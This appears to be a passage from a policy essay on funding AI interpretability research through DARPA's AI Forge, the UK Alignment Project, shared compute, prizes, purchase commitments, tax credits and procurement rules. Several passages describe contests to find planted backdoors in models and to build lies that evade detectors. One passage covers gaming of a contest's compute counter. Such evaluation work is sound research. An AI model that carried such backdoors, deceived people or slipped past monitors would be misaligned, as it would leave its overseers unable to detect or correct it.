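The philanthropic contribution let a foundation use NSF's reviewers and its reach among universities, while NSF could offer a larger programme than it could have funded alone. The programme was still small compared with NSF's current spending on AI, which is over $700 million a year according to the agency's *Super Intelligence*. The whole $20 million would be less than 3% of one year's spending at that rate, and interpretability was only one of the programme's subjects.

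### AI Forge, from plan to call

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a technology programme on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the bounds their operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA was to lead the programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. The plan also called for the next national research strategy to prioritise these subjects, and it proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses. These were instructions to agencies, and the plan provided no money to carry them out.

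The programme became AI Forge. In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA mentions no university participants, although universities were to do the research. On 1 June DARPA published a guide with fifteen research challenges, five of them under interpretability.

One of the five is about causation. DARPA objects that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and asks for testable claims about which internal mechanisms produce a decision and how they behave under stress. The rabbit-to-mouse experiment tested a causal claim of this kind, but only on a single word. DARPA wants operators to be able to use such claims to predict and audit a model's behaviour where lives depend on it.

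Another challenge is to automate the work, because experts can't examine every model by hand. The resulting systems would write explanations suited to different users and cover images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that their explanations could be fluent but untrue, as translations of activations sometimes are, so it also asks for continuous verification.

A third challenge concerns AI agents, which plan, use tools and store memories over many steps. DARPA wants methods that reconstruct why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. If a monitor detects something odd, these methods should produce a testable hypothesis about its origin.

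The remaining two challenges have less to do with model internals. One is to find the root cause of failures that emerge only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. The other is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, including systems with more expertise than the people who check them. Both are worth funding, but AI Forge's interpretability money may not all go to studying model internals.

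DARPA asks for rigorous benchmarks but sets no numerical target for any of the five. A target could be quite simple. Suppose it required a method to catch 80% of planted flaws and wrongly flag no more than 1% of sound behaviours, on models that its developers had never seen. If 1% of behaviours are flawed, the share of alarms that are right would be

0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

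The hypothetical scan described earlier, which caught more flaws but had a 5% false-alarm rate, scored only 15%. A team that missed such a target could still publish something valuable, but DARPA would know by how much the team had missed.

### What AI Forge has solicited so far

The June guide came with a request for universities to describe their capabilities, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year.

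The first call had tighter terms. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists a total budget cap of $1.5 million per project, which includes overhead but not computing costs. A university that charges overhead at 50% of direct costs would have $1 million left for research.

Each university could submit one five-page outline on one challenge. If a university submitted several, only the first valid one would count, which rewards a well-organised research office more than a good idea. A research organisation, Riverside Research, passes the outlines to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and selects the winners. Riverside then negotiates the contracts. After twelve months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

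Short projects are a sensible response to XAI's problem, since a one-year project is less likely to be overtaken by changes in the technology. But a professor who has to recruit students and build tools first may have little of the year left, so the format favours groups that already have both. DARPA also plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the programme could drop or rewrite a challenge before a team finishes its work on it.

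DARPA expects the teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences. This is a strength of the programme, since a subsidy does little good if the findings stay secret.

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and the principal investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval. National laboratories can't participate, and companies can join only as partners or subcontractors. These limits are understandable in a defence programme, but interpretability is a small international field, and many of its experienced researchers work at companies or nonprofits.

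The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme's website then showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. In late November the home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed the challenges for a second cycle but no awards. It still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule.

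By then, sixteen months had passed since the AI Action Plan. This isn't unusually slow, as XAI took about two years to go from its first plans to its first working teams. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in the same period.

The second cycle has nine challenges, down from fifteen, and two of them concern interpretability, down from five. These two are to detect emerging failures early enough to act, and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. Work on checking AI-generated science has moved to a new research area called assurance, along with the question of how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The narrower list is an improvement because both remaining interpretability challenges can be tested with a clear pass or fail, such as whether a method predicted a failure.

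### What a national-security programme leaves out

AI Forge is for people who use AI in military and intelligence work. They need to know when a system will fail, and these systems often act too fast for a person to check each action. Much of this also applies to civilian uses of AI. A method that finds the cause of an agent's mistake in a military exercise might well do the same for an agent at a bank.

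DARPA's challenges don't cover the explanation that a bank owes someone it has refused a loan, or the evidence that a regulator would need before fining a developer. DARPA comes closest in the robustness part of its June guide, where it asks for benchmarks that certification officials could rely on, with attention to repeatability and validity, but those would measure resistance to attack. A civilian agency that wanted similar benchmarks for interpretability would have to pay for them or persuade DARPA to add them in a later cycle.

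The programme's relationship with AI companies is a more serious concern. Companies helped choose the challenges, and DARPA plans a forum where they will help universities and government guide the projects. DARPA's programme page tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Some involvement is unavoidable because universities need the companies' models and expertise, but it weakens the independence that makes outside research worth funding. The governing council could protect that independence by reserving some awards for tests that companies have no say in.

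The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating models for security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It has no power to approve or ban a model. Research from AI Forge could improve its voluntary evaluations fairly soon, but no American regulator is in place to turn the results into a compulsory test.

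### The Alignment Project

Britain leads an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The fund started in 2025 with £15 million and had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects by the end of its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some recipients also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the institute's researchers.

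The fund's average grant is well below AI Forge's limit, but the fund is open to a wider range of disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science. Its supporters include government bodies in Canada and Australia, and it is not tied to military uses.

The fund's other supporters include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Their money makes the fund larger but may not increase total research funding, since the companies might have spent the same amount on outside research anyway. The research may also criticise the models of firms that help pay for it. A common fund with many backers is better than direct grants because no researcher depends on a single company, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to embarrass several backers at once.

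It would be wrong to count the full £27 million as public support for interpretability, because the fund covers alignment, a much broader field, and includes private contributions. The UK AI Security Institute publishes no separate total for interpretability on the fund's page. If a fifth of the money went to interpretability, that would be £5.4 million, but the real share could be much higher or lower.

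Applications are now closed. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Gaps between funding rounds can matter to researchers as much as the size of a grant. A team that has spent a year learning to work with a model's internals may break up if it has to wait another year to apply again, because its members can easily find jobs at AI companies.

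The British government also employs researchers directly. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. A permanent team can repeat old experiments or maintain benchmarks, work that wins few grants. It can also negotiate with companies once for all its staff, while universities would each have to negotiate separately.

### Shared computers, open models and tools

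Some of the most useful public support comes as equipment. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Few university groups can afford these chips, and a group that bought them would leave them idle much of the time.

In 2024, NSF gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility run by Northeastern University. The facility keeps large open models loaded on its computers so that many researchers can use the same copy for different experiments. A researcher writes a short program that specifies a text, the layers of the model to examine, and any changes to make to the activations there. The facility runs the model on the text, makes those changes during the run, and returns the values the researcher requested.

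An ordinary commercial interface only accepts a prompt and returns text. With the shared facility, a student can train a linear probe on a very large model, or push its activations in some direction and see what changes, without owning the hardware. Another group can run the same program on the same model, which makes it cheaper to check a published result.

Companies also give away tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large set of sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma models, so other researchers don't have to train their own. The *AuditBench* models are public too. A team with a modest grant can do more if it starts from such material, so paying someone to maintain these resources may do more good than funding another method.

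Shared facilities work only with models whose weights are available, though some of these are large and recent. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and NIST reports that its centre has assessed the model. But a method's error rate on an open model may not hold for the private models that a law would mainly target.

### Access to private models

Computing credits do not necessarily give researchers access to a model's internals. In AI Forge's first cycle, teams were to use leading models through the cloud, and GovSignals told them to estimate how many credits they would need, with no fixed limit per project. Credits for a company's model normally cover answers to prompts but not access to activations. That would be enough for a team studying failures without access to internals, but a team looking for the internal causes of a decision would need either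 an open model or a special agreement with the company.

A company could make such an agreement without handing over its model's weights. It could run something like Northeastern's facility on its own computers, with its own model. Outside researchers would submit the measurements they wanted to run, and the company would return the results. The company would have to limit how much anyone could extract, since a large enough collection of activations could help a competitor copy the model. It would also have to let researchers confirm that they were examining the same model that customers use. These are difficult engineering problems, but a grant can pay someone to solve them. A government could also require companies to offer this form of access if they want a say in a publicly funded programme.

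In OpenAI's embedded assessments, each of the four assessors, including Goodfire, works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These conditions are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, and outsiders who can question staff may learn things they couldn't learn through an interface. The scope of the agreement matters more than the right to publish, because assessors can't report on parts of the model that the agreement doesn't cover. Such access also helps only the organisations OpenAI has chosen. A university team with a new method and a public grant would still have to negotiate its own access.

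## Prizes, purchase commitments, tax credits and government buying

Grants fund research whether or not it succeeds. A government can also pay only for results, cut taxes for companies that do the research, or favour suppliers whose models are easier to understand. The Federation of American Scientists proposes all of these for interpretability in its memo on American technological leadership.

The memo makes three recommendations. The national research strategy should list interpretability as a priority, and Congress should fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits, advance market commitments and early government purchases. Federal agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and fix security weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use. When agencies buy AI for such uses, they should prefer more interpretable systems.

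The Federation admits that a buying preference requires a way to rank companies' interpretability efforts, and that this is currently difficult to define. Making companies disclose how they use interpretability might not be enough to rank them, and standard benchmarks may be premature. The Federation hopes that the research under its first two recommendations will eventually supply the measurements needed for a ranking.

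Most of the other tools on its list have the same problem. Nobody can award a prize or honour a purchase commitment without a way to tell who has succeeded. A tax credit needs no such test, so it also pays for work that achieves nothing.

### When a prize is worth entering

A prize is the simplest kind of pull funding. Suppose a research effort costs C and succeeds with probability p, and the government offers a reward R for success. A team that cares only about the money will enter if the reward it can expect covers its cost:

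pR ≥ C, or R ≥ C/p

A $30 million effort with a 20% chance of success needs a reward of at least $150 million to break even on average. The government would pay this one time in five, so its expected payment is $30 million, the same as a grant for the full cost. But the team bears the risk of failure, so it has to judge its own odds honestly. A team that privately puts its chances at 5% would accept a $30 million grant but would not compete for a $150 million prize, because its expected winnings would be only $7.5 million.

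Competition raises the reward that each team needs. If two such teams enter, and each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, each wins with probability

0.2 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.18

The reward then has to be about $167 million. In return, the public gets a 36% chance of a working method instead of 20%.

A company that can use or sell the method will accept a smaller prize. If success is worth another $100 million to the company, a prize of $50 million is enough. Universities can't take on the risk this way, so a government that wants them to compete will probably have to give them grants as well.

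### The DARPA Grand Challenge

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, but the best covered only about seven miles, so DARPA did not award the prize.

The agency doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it received 195 applications, up from 106, and chose 23 finalists through videos, site visits and a qualifying event. Five vehicles completed the new 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's entry won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next. All but one of the finalists travelled farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

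This was a great deal of progress in 19 months, though some of it might have happened anyway. DARPA had no comparison group, and it was reporting to the legislature that had authorised the prizes. Still, a research contract probably would not have brought in so many new teams so quickly.

The $2 million prize alone can't explain why teams entered DARPA's contest. Divided among the 195 applicants, it would be about $10,000 each, and Stanford's team had roughly 50 people. Teams also had sponsors, publicity and the prospect of later contracts. DARPA barred them from charging expenses to government contracts, so others paid for most of the research. In addition to the prize, DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the contest, nearly four times as much. A sponsor that budgets only for a contest's prize may not have enough money to run it.

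DARPA also had an unusually good test, because anyone could tell whether a vehicle had finished and how long it took. The agency closed the area to teams ten weeks ahead and revealed the exact course two hours before the start, to stop them from preparing for one particular route. Success on the course was also close to what the military wanted, a vehicle that could carry supplies over rough ground.

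### Buying vaccines in advance

In an advance market commitment, a funder promises a company sales instead of a single payment. This addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has spent money developing a vaccine and building a factory, it can't get that money back by walking away, so a large buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making another dose. A company that foresees this may never build the factory. A binding promise about price, made beforehand, gives it a reason to build.

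The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design it, describe it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A company that committed to supply X million doses a year, out of a projected need of 200 million, secured X/200 of the fund, paid as a subsidy on its first sales. Pfizer and GSK each initially committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which secured each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

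Tying the subsidy to capacity was important because, under a flat subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the programme's vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had support in the same countries over a similar period but no advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differ in other ways, and Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual for the programme as a whole.

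The programme also aimed to speed up research, but did poorly at this. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), the medicines campaign of Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the programme, commissioned *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, which found very little influence on research because two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease. The final evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new products in the pipeline, though it credited the programme with larger supplies and vials that hold several doses.

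The pneumococcal programme is good evidence that a purchase commitment can expand production of something that nearly exists, but weak evidence that one can lead to a new technology. A validated test of a model's internals is much further from completion than those vaccines were. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design for a commitment differs markedly depending on how far along the product is.

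To support interpretability, the government might promise to buy audits of AI models from the first team whose method meets a set standard. If it paid $500,000 for an audit that cost the team $100,000, the team would make $400,000 on each one. The team would need 375 orders to earn the $150 million in the example above. The government would have to keep a promise of that size through several elections.

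In the vaccine scheme, countries paid part of the price themselves, and this feature would be worth copying. Kremer and colleagues consider it an important check for technologies that are still far off, because a product can meet a technical specification and still be useless. Agencies that ordered audits could likewise pay a share from their own budgets. Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies lobby for specifications that fit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. A firm that sells sparse autoencoders, for example, would have a strong incentive to lobby for a standard that requires them.

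### Prizes for interpretability itself

Private sponsors already offer prizes for interpretability research. The company Martian has put up $1 million, with a focus on models that write code. Code is a suitable subject because researchers can run a program, inspect each step and check whether the result is correct. Martian lists four complaints a sceptic could make about the field: findings do not generalise beyond the cases they came from, engineers rarely use the tools, explanations cover only fragments of a model's behaviour, and the methods do not scale to the largest models.

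These are sensible priorities, but they don't specify what result would win a prize. Martian awards both grants and prizes according to how much progress a paper could make on the four problems, so entrants depend on the judges' opinion much as grant applicants do. The money is also too little to fund one project at AI Forge's limit of $1.5 million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has tried a contest with a numerical score, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants receive the weights of a small neural network, chosen at random, and must estimate its average output over random inputs. They could run the network on many inputs and average the outputs, which requires no knowledge of its internals. ARC hopes for methods that calculate the answer from the weights, because sampling might miss a dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare situations.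 Entries with smaller squared errors score better, and each may use only a fixed amount of computation.

Even this clear rule was difficult to apply. ARC warned from the start that entrants could hack the software that counts their computation. In Phase 1, entrants could run calculations outside the counter, but the organisers counted the time against them. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), from the company that hosts the contest, announced a ban on such calculations and listed the tricks it covers, from compiled code to work done while the counter is busy.

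The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, which was within the rules but not what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was hoping to find. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which gives other approaches a better chance. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also offer a separate award of $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that, in ARC's judgement, most improves understanding.

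A sponsor offering about $150,000 can fix its rules between phases, and entrants will mostly forgive it. A government that has promised $150 million would find this harder, because companies would have invested relying on the original rules. It would do better to run a cheap contest first, watch how people exploit the scoring, and only then commit a large sum.

### Writing a test worth paying for

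The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is one candidate for such a test. It compares methods that researchers had previously judged by different measures. One track tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

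A method proposes a circuit for the task. The evaluator leaves the circuit alone and gives every other component the activation it would have had for a different sentence. If the method has found the right components, the model should answer much as before. Let m be the margin by which the model favours one answer over another. The score for a circuit C in a full model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

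where ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 with the circuit intact, f is 0.75, so the circuit accounts for three quarters of the difference.

A large enough circuit will always score well, since the whole model scores 1. The evaluator therefore calculates f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and uses the area under the curve. A second measure uses the area between the curve and 1, which penalises a circuit for any departure from the full model's behaviour, including doing the task better.

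The benchmark has advantages as a basis for payment. Other laboratories can reproduce its scores. Entrants submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which for the sentence task uses names and objects absent from the public data. The benchmark can also produce unwelcome results. In a second track, on finding where a model represents a given concept, Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw activations.

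But paying $150 million for a high score on this benchmark would be a mistake. The benchmark measures whether a method can locate the parts of a model that perform a task somebody has already specified. Its four tasks are simple, such as arithmetic and school science questions, and the largest model has eight billion weights. A team could get the highest score without being able to find a hidden flaw in any model. The benchmark would work better as a cheap qualifying round, like the 200-metre trial course DARPA used before its desert race.

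Sealed models with planted flaws, as in the auditing experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5, come closer to what a regulator needs, if the sponsor also includes some models without flaws. There have already been small prizes for finding planted flaws. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest to find four backdoors in a model by any means, with a $1,000 prize for each. Of the five successful entries, two found all four backdoors, two found three, and one found one.

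Four backdoors are enough for a $4,000 contest, but a larger reward needs a larger test, mainly because of false alarms. Under the hypothetical target from the discussion of AI Forge, a method may wrongly flag no more than 1% of sound cases. To be 95% confident that a method meets this target, an evaluator would have to run it on 299 sound cases without a single false alarm, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. *AuditBench* has no sound cases for such a test, because all 56 of its models are flawed.

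Repeated attempts would undermine even a test of that size. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% should fail, and it would pass a single attempt only about 1% of the time. If its developers could enter 20 variants with independent results, at least one would pass about 20% of the time. The rules would have to limit each team to a few entries and use new models for every round.

Entrants might also detect the training used to plant a flaw instead of the flaw itself. Narrow training leaves traces in a model, so a team could build a tool that flags every model that has recently had narrow training of any kind. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to give the models without planted flaws equally narrow but harmless training. It would also help to make entrants describe each flaw and to penalise wrong descriptions, so that they gain nothing by listing many guesses.

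A sponsor can pay people to look for such loopholes. Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* invited proposals in 2026 for the first half of a lie-detection contest. (NDIF is the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared facility at Northeastern University.) Selected teams receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing to build a collection of lies that current detectors would struggle to catch, and another $15,000 if they deliver what they agreed to. The collections stay private until other teams have tried their detectors on them. The organisers want to know how much better detectors work with access to a model's internals than with outside questioning alone.

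The organisers' definition of a lie shows that a specification can depend on large assumptions. A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and they measure its beliefs by whether it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This is a reasonable working definition for research, but with $150 million at stake, a losing team's lawyers would dispute whether the model had any beliefs.

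A sponsor also has to decide whether methods that ignore a model's internals may win. ARC allows them. The best tool in *AuditBench* was one of these, so a prompting method would have won an open prize based on that test. That would be a good outcome for a government that wants safer models, and refusing a cheaper method that worked would be odd. A government that wants interpretability because it expects outside questioning to fail later should still allow any method, but test for planted flaws that questioning can't find.

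### Tax credits

A research tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. With a 10% credit, a company that spends $20 million on qualifying research pays $2 million less in tax. Officials don't have to choose projects or judge results, and the company can start right away.

The best evidence that such credits work comes from Britain, where smaller companies could claim more generous relief than larger ones. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) compared companies just below the size limit with companies just above it, which should otherwise have been much alike. A 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research led companies to do about 2.6% more of it. The study estimated that without the scheme, British business research would have been around 10% lower between 2006 and 2011. A later version,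 *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), found that patenting rose too, that the effects lasted up to seven years, and that companies working on similar technologies also became more innovative.

These effects are large, but they came from companies that were short of money. An interpretability start-up might respond the same way, but a leading AI developer that can raise billions from investors probably wouldn't. The difference greatly affects how much extra research the public gets for its money. Suppose a company already spends $20 million on interpretability and gets a 10% credit. If it responds as strongly as the British companies did, it raises its spending by roughly 26%, to $25.2 million, and the public pays about $2.5 million for $5.2 million of extra research. If its response is only a fifth as strong, it adds about $1 million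 of research, and the public pays $2.1 million, mostly for work the company would have done anyway.

A government could limit the waste by giving the tax credit only for spending above an earlier year's level. It would then pay nothing for the original $20 million. But a company that had neglected interpretability would have the lowest starting point and so the most to gain, and its more diligent rivals would resent that.

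Relabelling is a harder problem. The American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) raises the concern that companies claim the relief for projects they already had, or expand only their worst ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* measured the first of these. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a threshold. Reported research spending rose significantly, but relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the total reported.

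The Chinese companies had to pass off ordinary expenses as research. A special credit for interpretability would make relabelling easier, because an AI developer could reclassify spending from one kind of research to another. An engineer who examines activations to find out why a model gives wrong answers is doing both interpretability, under most definitions, and routine product development. A tax inspector, and perhaps even the engineer, could hardly tell the two apart.

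A narrower credit, limited to work by outside laboratories that publish their results, would be easier to check because an inspector could examine the invoice and the paper. It would also direct money towards replication and measuring error rates. The Federation's other version, a credit for businesses that adopt interpretable AI, would need a definition of which AI is interpretable, and, as noted, there is no ranking on which to base one.

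### Preferences in government purchasing

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies count a lack of understanding of a system as part of its cost. For example, supplier A might offer an opaque system for $10 million, and supplier B one with good internal monitoring for $11 million. If the agency estimates that A's system has a 5% chance of a serious failure costing $40 million, its expected loss is $2 million. If B's monitoring would prevent half of such failures, B's expected loss is $1 million, and both bids come to $12 million.

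B would win by $200,000 if the monitoring prevented 60% of failures and lose by the same amount if it prevented 40%. The result depends on a percentage that nobody has measured. An agency could instead use a fixed preference and treat every interpretable bid as, say, 10% cheaper than it is. It would then not need the estimate, but it would still have to decide which bids qualify, and the losing supplier would have good reason to challenge that decision.

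A preference may also be too small to change anyone's research plans. If B makes a 20% profit on its $11 million contract, it earns $2.2 million. To justify the $30 million effort with a one-in-five chance of success, B would have to win about 68 extra contracts of that size if the effort succeeded. Purchasing is more likely to make companies offer tools they already have than to make them invent new ones.

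The Federation proposes that agencies act as buyers of first resort for new tools, buying early versions of interpretability software before there is much of a private market. An agency doing this would not have to rank AI models, but it would need staff who could use the software and were willing to say when it didn't work. A young company would gain a demanding customer, which might be worth more to it than the revenue from the sale.

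The US government has used its purchasing rules to influence what language models do, though not to promote interpretability. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It let suppliers meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the model's standing instructions, and told officials not to demand model weights where they could avoid it. The order did not require suppliers to disclose anything about how a model works internally.

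An agency could add a modest request without waiting for a ranking. The contract could require the supplier to offer a service like Northeastern's for its own model, and the agency could give bidders a fixed, published number of points for agreeing. Officials can check whether a supplier has provided access to the model's activations, even while researchers disagree about what the activations mean.

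## The argument that rules should wait for the science

A government can fund interpretability research, or ask its suppliers for access to activations, before the methods are reliable. Requiring companies to scan their models is another matter. A common argument holds that any such mandate should wait until the science is mature. It has four premises:

1. Lawmakers can't specify a method that is still immature.
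2. A premature rule fixes poor practice in place or gives false assurance.
3. Knowledge will improve soon.
4. Waiting costs little in the meantime.

The first three premises could all be true and waiting could still be a mistake, if enough harm happened in the meantime.

### Three versions of the argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei applied the argument to interpretability. He described the field's long-run aim as a kind of MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, along with many other problems. Because the practice was so undeveloped in April 2025, he thought it made no sense to mandate it "at least at this stage", and that it was not even clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before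 release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had made a broader version of the argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on large AI models. The bill would have made developers adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

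Newsom's complaint about size would apply however mature the science was. SB 1047 also probably demanded little that the science couldn't support. Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Amodei recommended something similar seven months later. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He added that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

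Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers had published a more careful statement of the same view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They asked in particular for studies of marginal risk, the extra danger that an AI model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. They still favoured some government action, including more transparency and an early-warning system. They also wanted a blueprint that pairs possible findings with policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears.

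Newsom and the seventeen researchers wanted evidence that a danger exists, while Amodei wanted a test that works. A government may have either without the other. For example, it might be sure that models can help attackers break into computer systems but have no reliable scan for that ability. More evidence of the danger would not improve the scan.

Amodei observed that nobody had solid evidence of AI models deceiving people in real-world use, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. A government that won't act on deception without strong evidence may therefore be waiting for the same immature interpretability methods both to establish the risk and to test for it.

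### Acting too early and acting too late

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei mentions the dilemma as one reason new technologies are hard to regulate well.

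For example, a requirement that models allow outside inspection would today mainly affect a handful of developers. Once thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies have built products on models that outsiders cannot inspect, the same requirement might force many of them to change suppliers or rebuild their systems.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge was concerned with losing control of a technology, whereas the evidence dilemma is mainly about harm that occurs while evidence is being gathered. The report recommends no particular policy, so it leaves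 open how much delay is worthwhile.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a rule requires companies to scan their models, at a cost of 10 a year. If the scanning method works, the rule prevents harm worth 30 a year, for a net gain of 20. If it doesn't work, the rule wastes 10 a year. Suppose also that the method has a 40% chance of working, that it takes a year to find out whether it does, and that the government is planning for five years.

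| Policy | Result if the method works (40%) | Result if it fails (60%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 100 | −50 | 10 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the method works, then decide | 80 | 0 | 32 |
| Adopt a rule now and repeal it after a year if the method fails | 100 | −10 | 34 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt the repealable rule | 80 | −10 | 26 |

Waiting easily beats a permanent rule, because it avoids five years of paying for a useless scan. But it loses narrowly to a rule that the government can repeal. In its first year, the repealable rule has an expected gain of

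0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2

and from then on the two policies give the same results.

The second row applies if people can learn without a rule whether the scan works, while the last row applies if nobody can tell until companies have to run it. In that last case, a government that waits a year faces the same odds with only four years left to benefit, so waiting leaves it 8 worse off than acting at once.

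So the choice depends on whether the government can reverse the rule and on whether learning requires one. Repeal has to be very reliable for the repealable rule to keep its small lead. If the government fails to repeal a useless rule with probability q, it wastes 10 a year for another four years, and the expected result falls to

34 − 0.6 × 40 × q = 34 − 24q

This equals 32 when q is 1/12, so a government that would leave at least one useless rule in twelve in force gains nothing by acting early if it could have learned the same thing by waiting. Many legislatures probably leave a larger share in force. But if learning requires a rule, acting now is better than waiting a year, by 10 to 8, even for a government that never repeals anything.

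The repealable rule must also have a high enough chance of success to beat waiting. The method's chance of working must exceed one in three if knowledge comes without a rule, but only one in eleven if a rule is the only way to get it.

### Writing an unfinished method into law

Amodei's doubt about what a law should ask for is reasonable if the law has to name a method. But lawmakers can state what a company has to find out and leave the choice of method to the people who do the work. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes something like this. It would require large developers to bring in an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage, even though Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of such evaluators does not yet exist.

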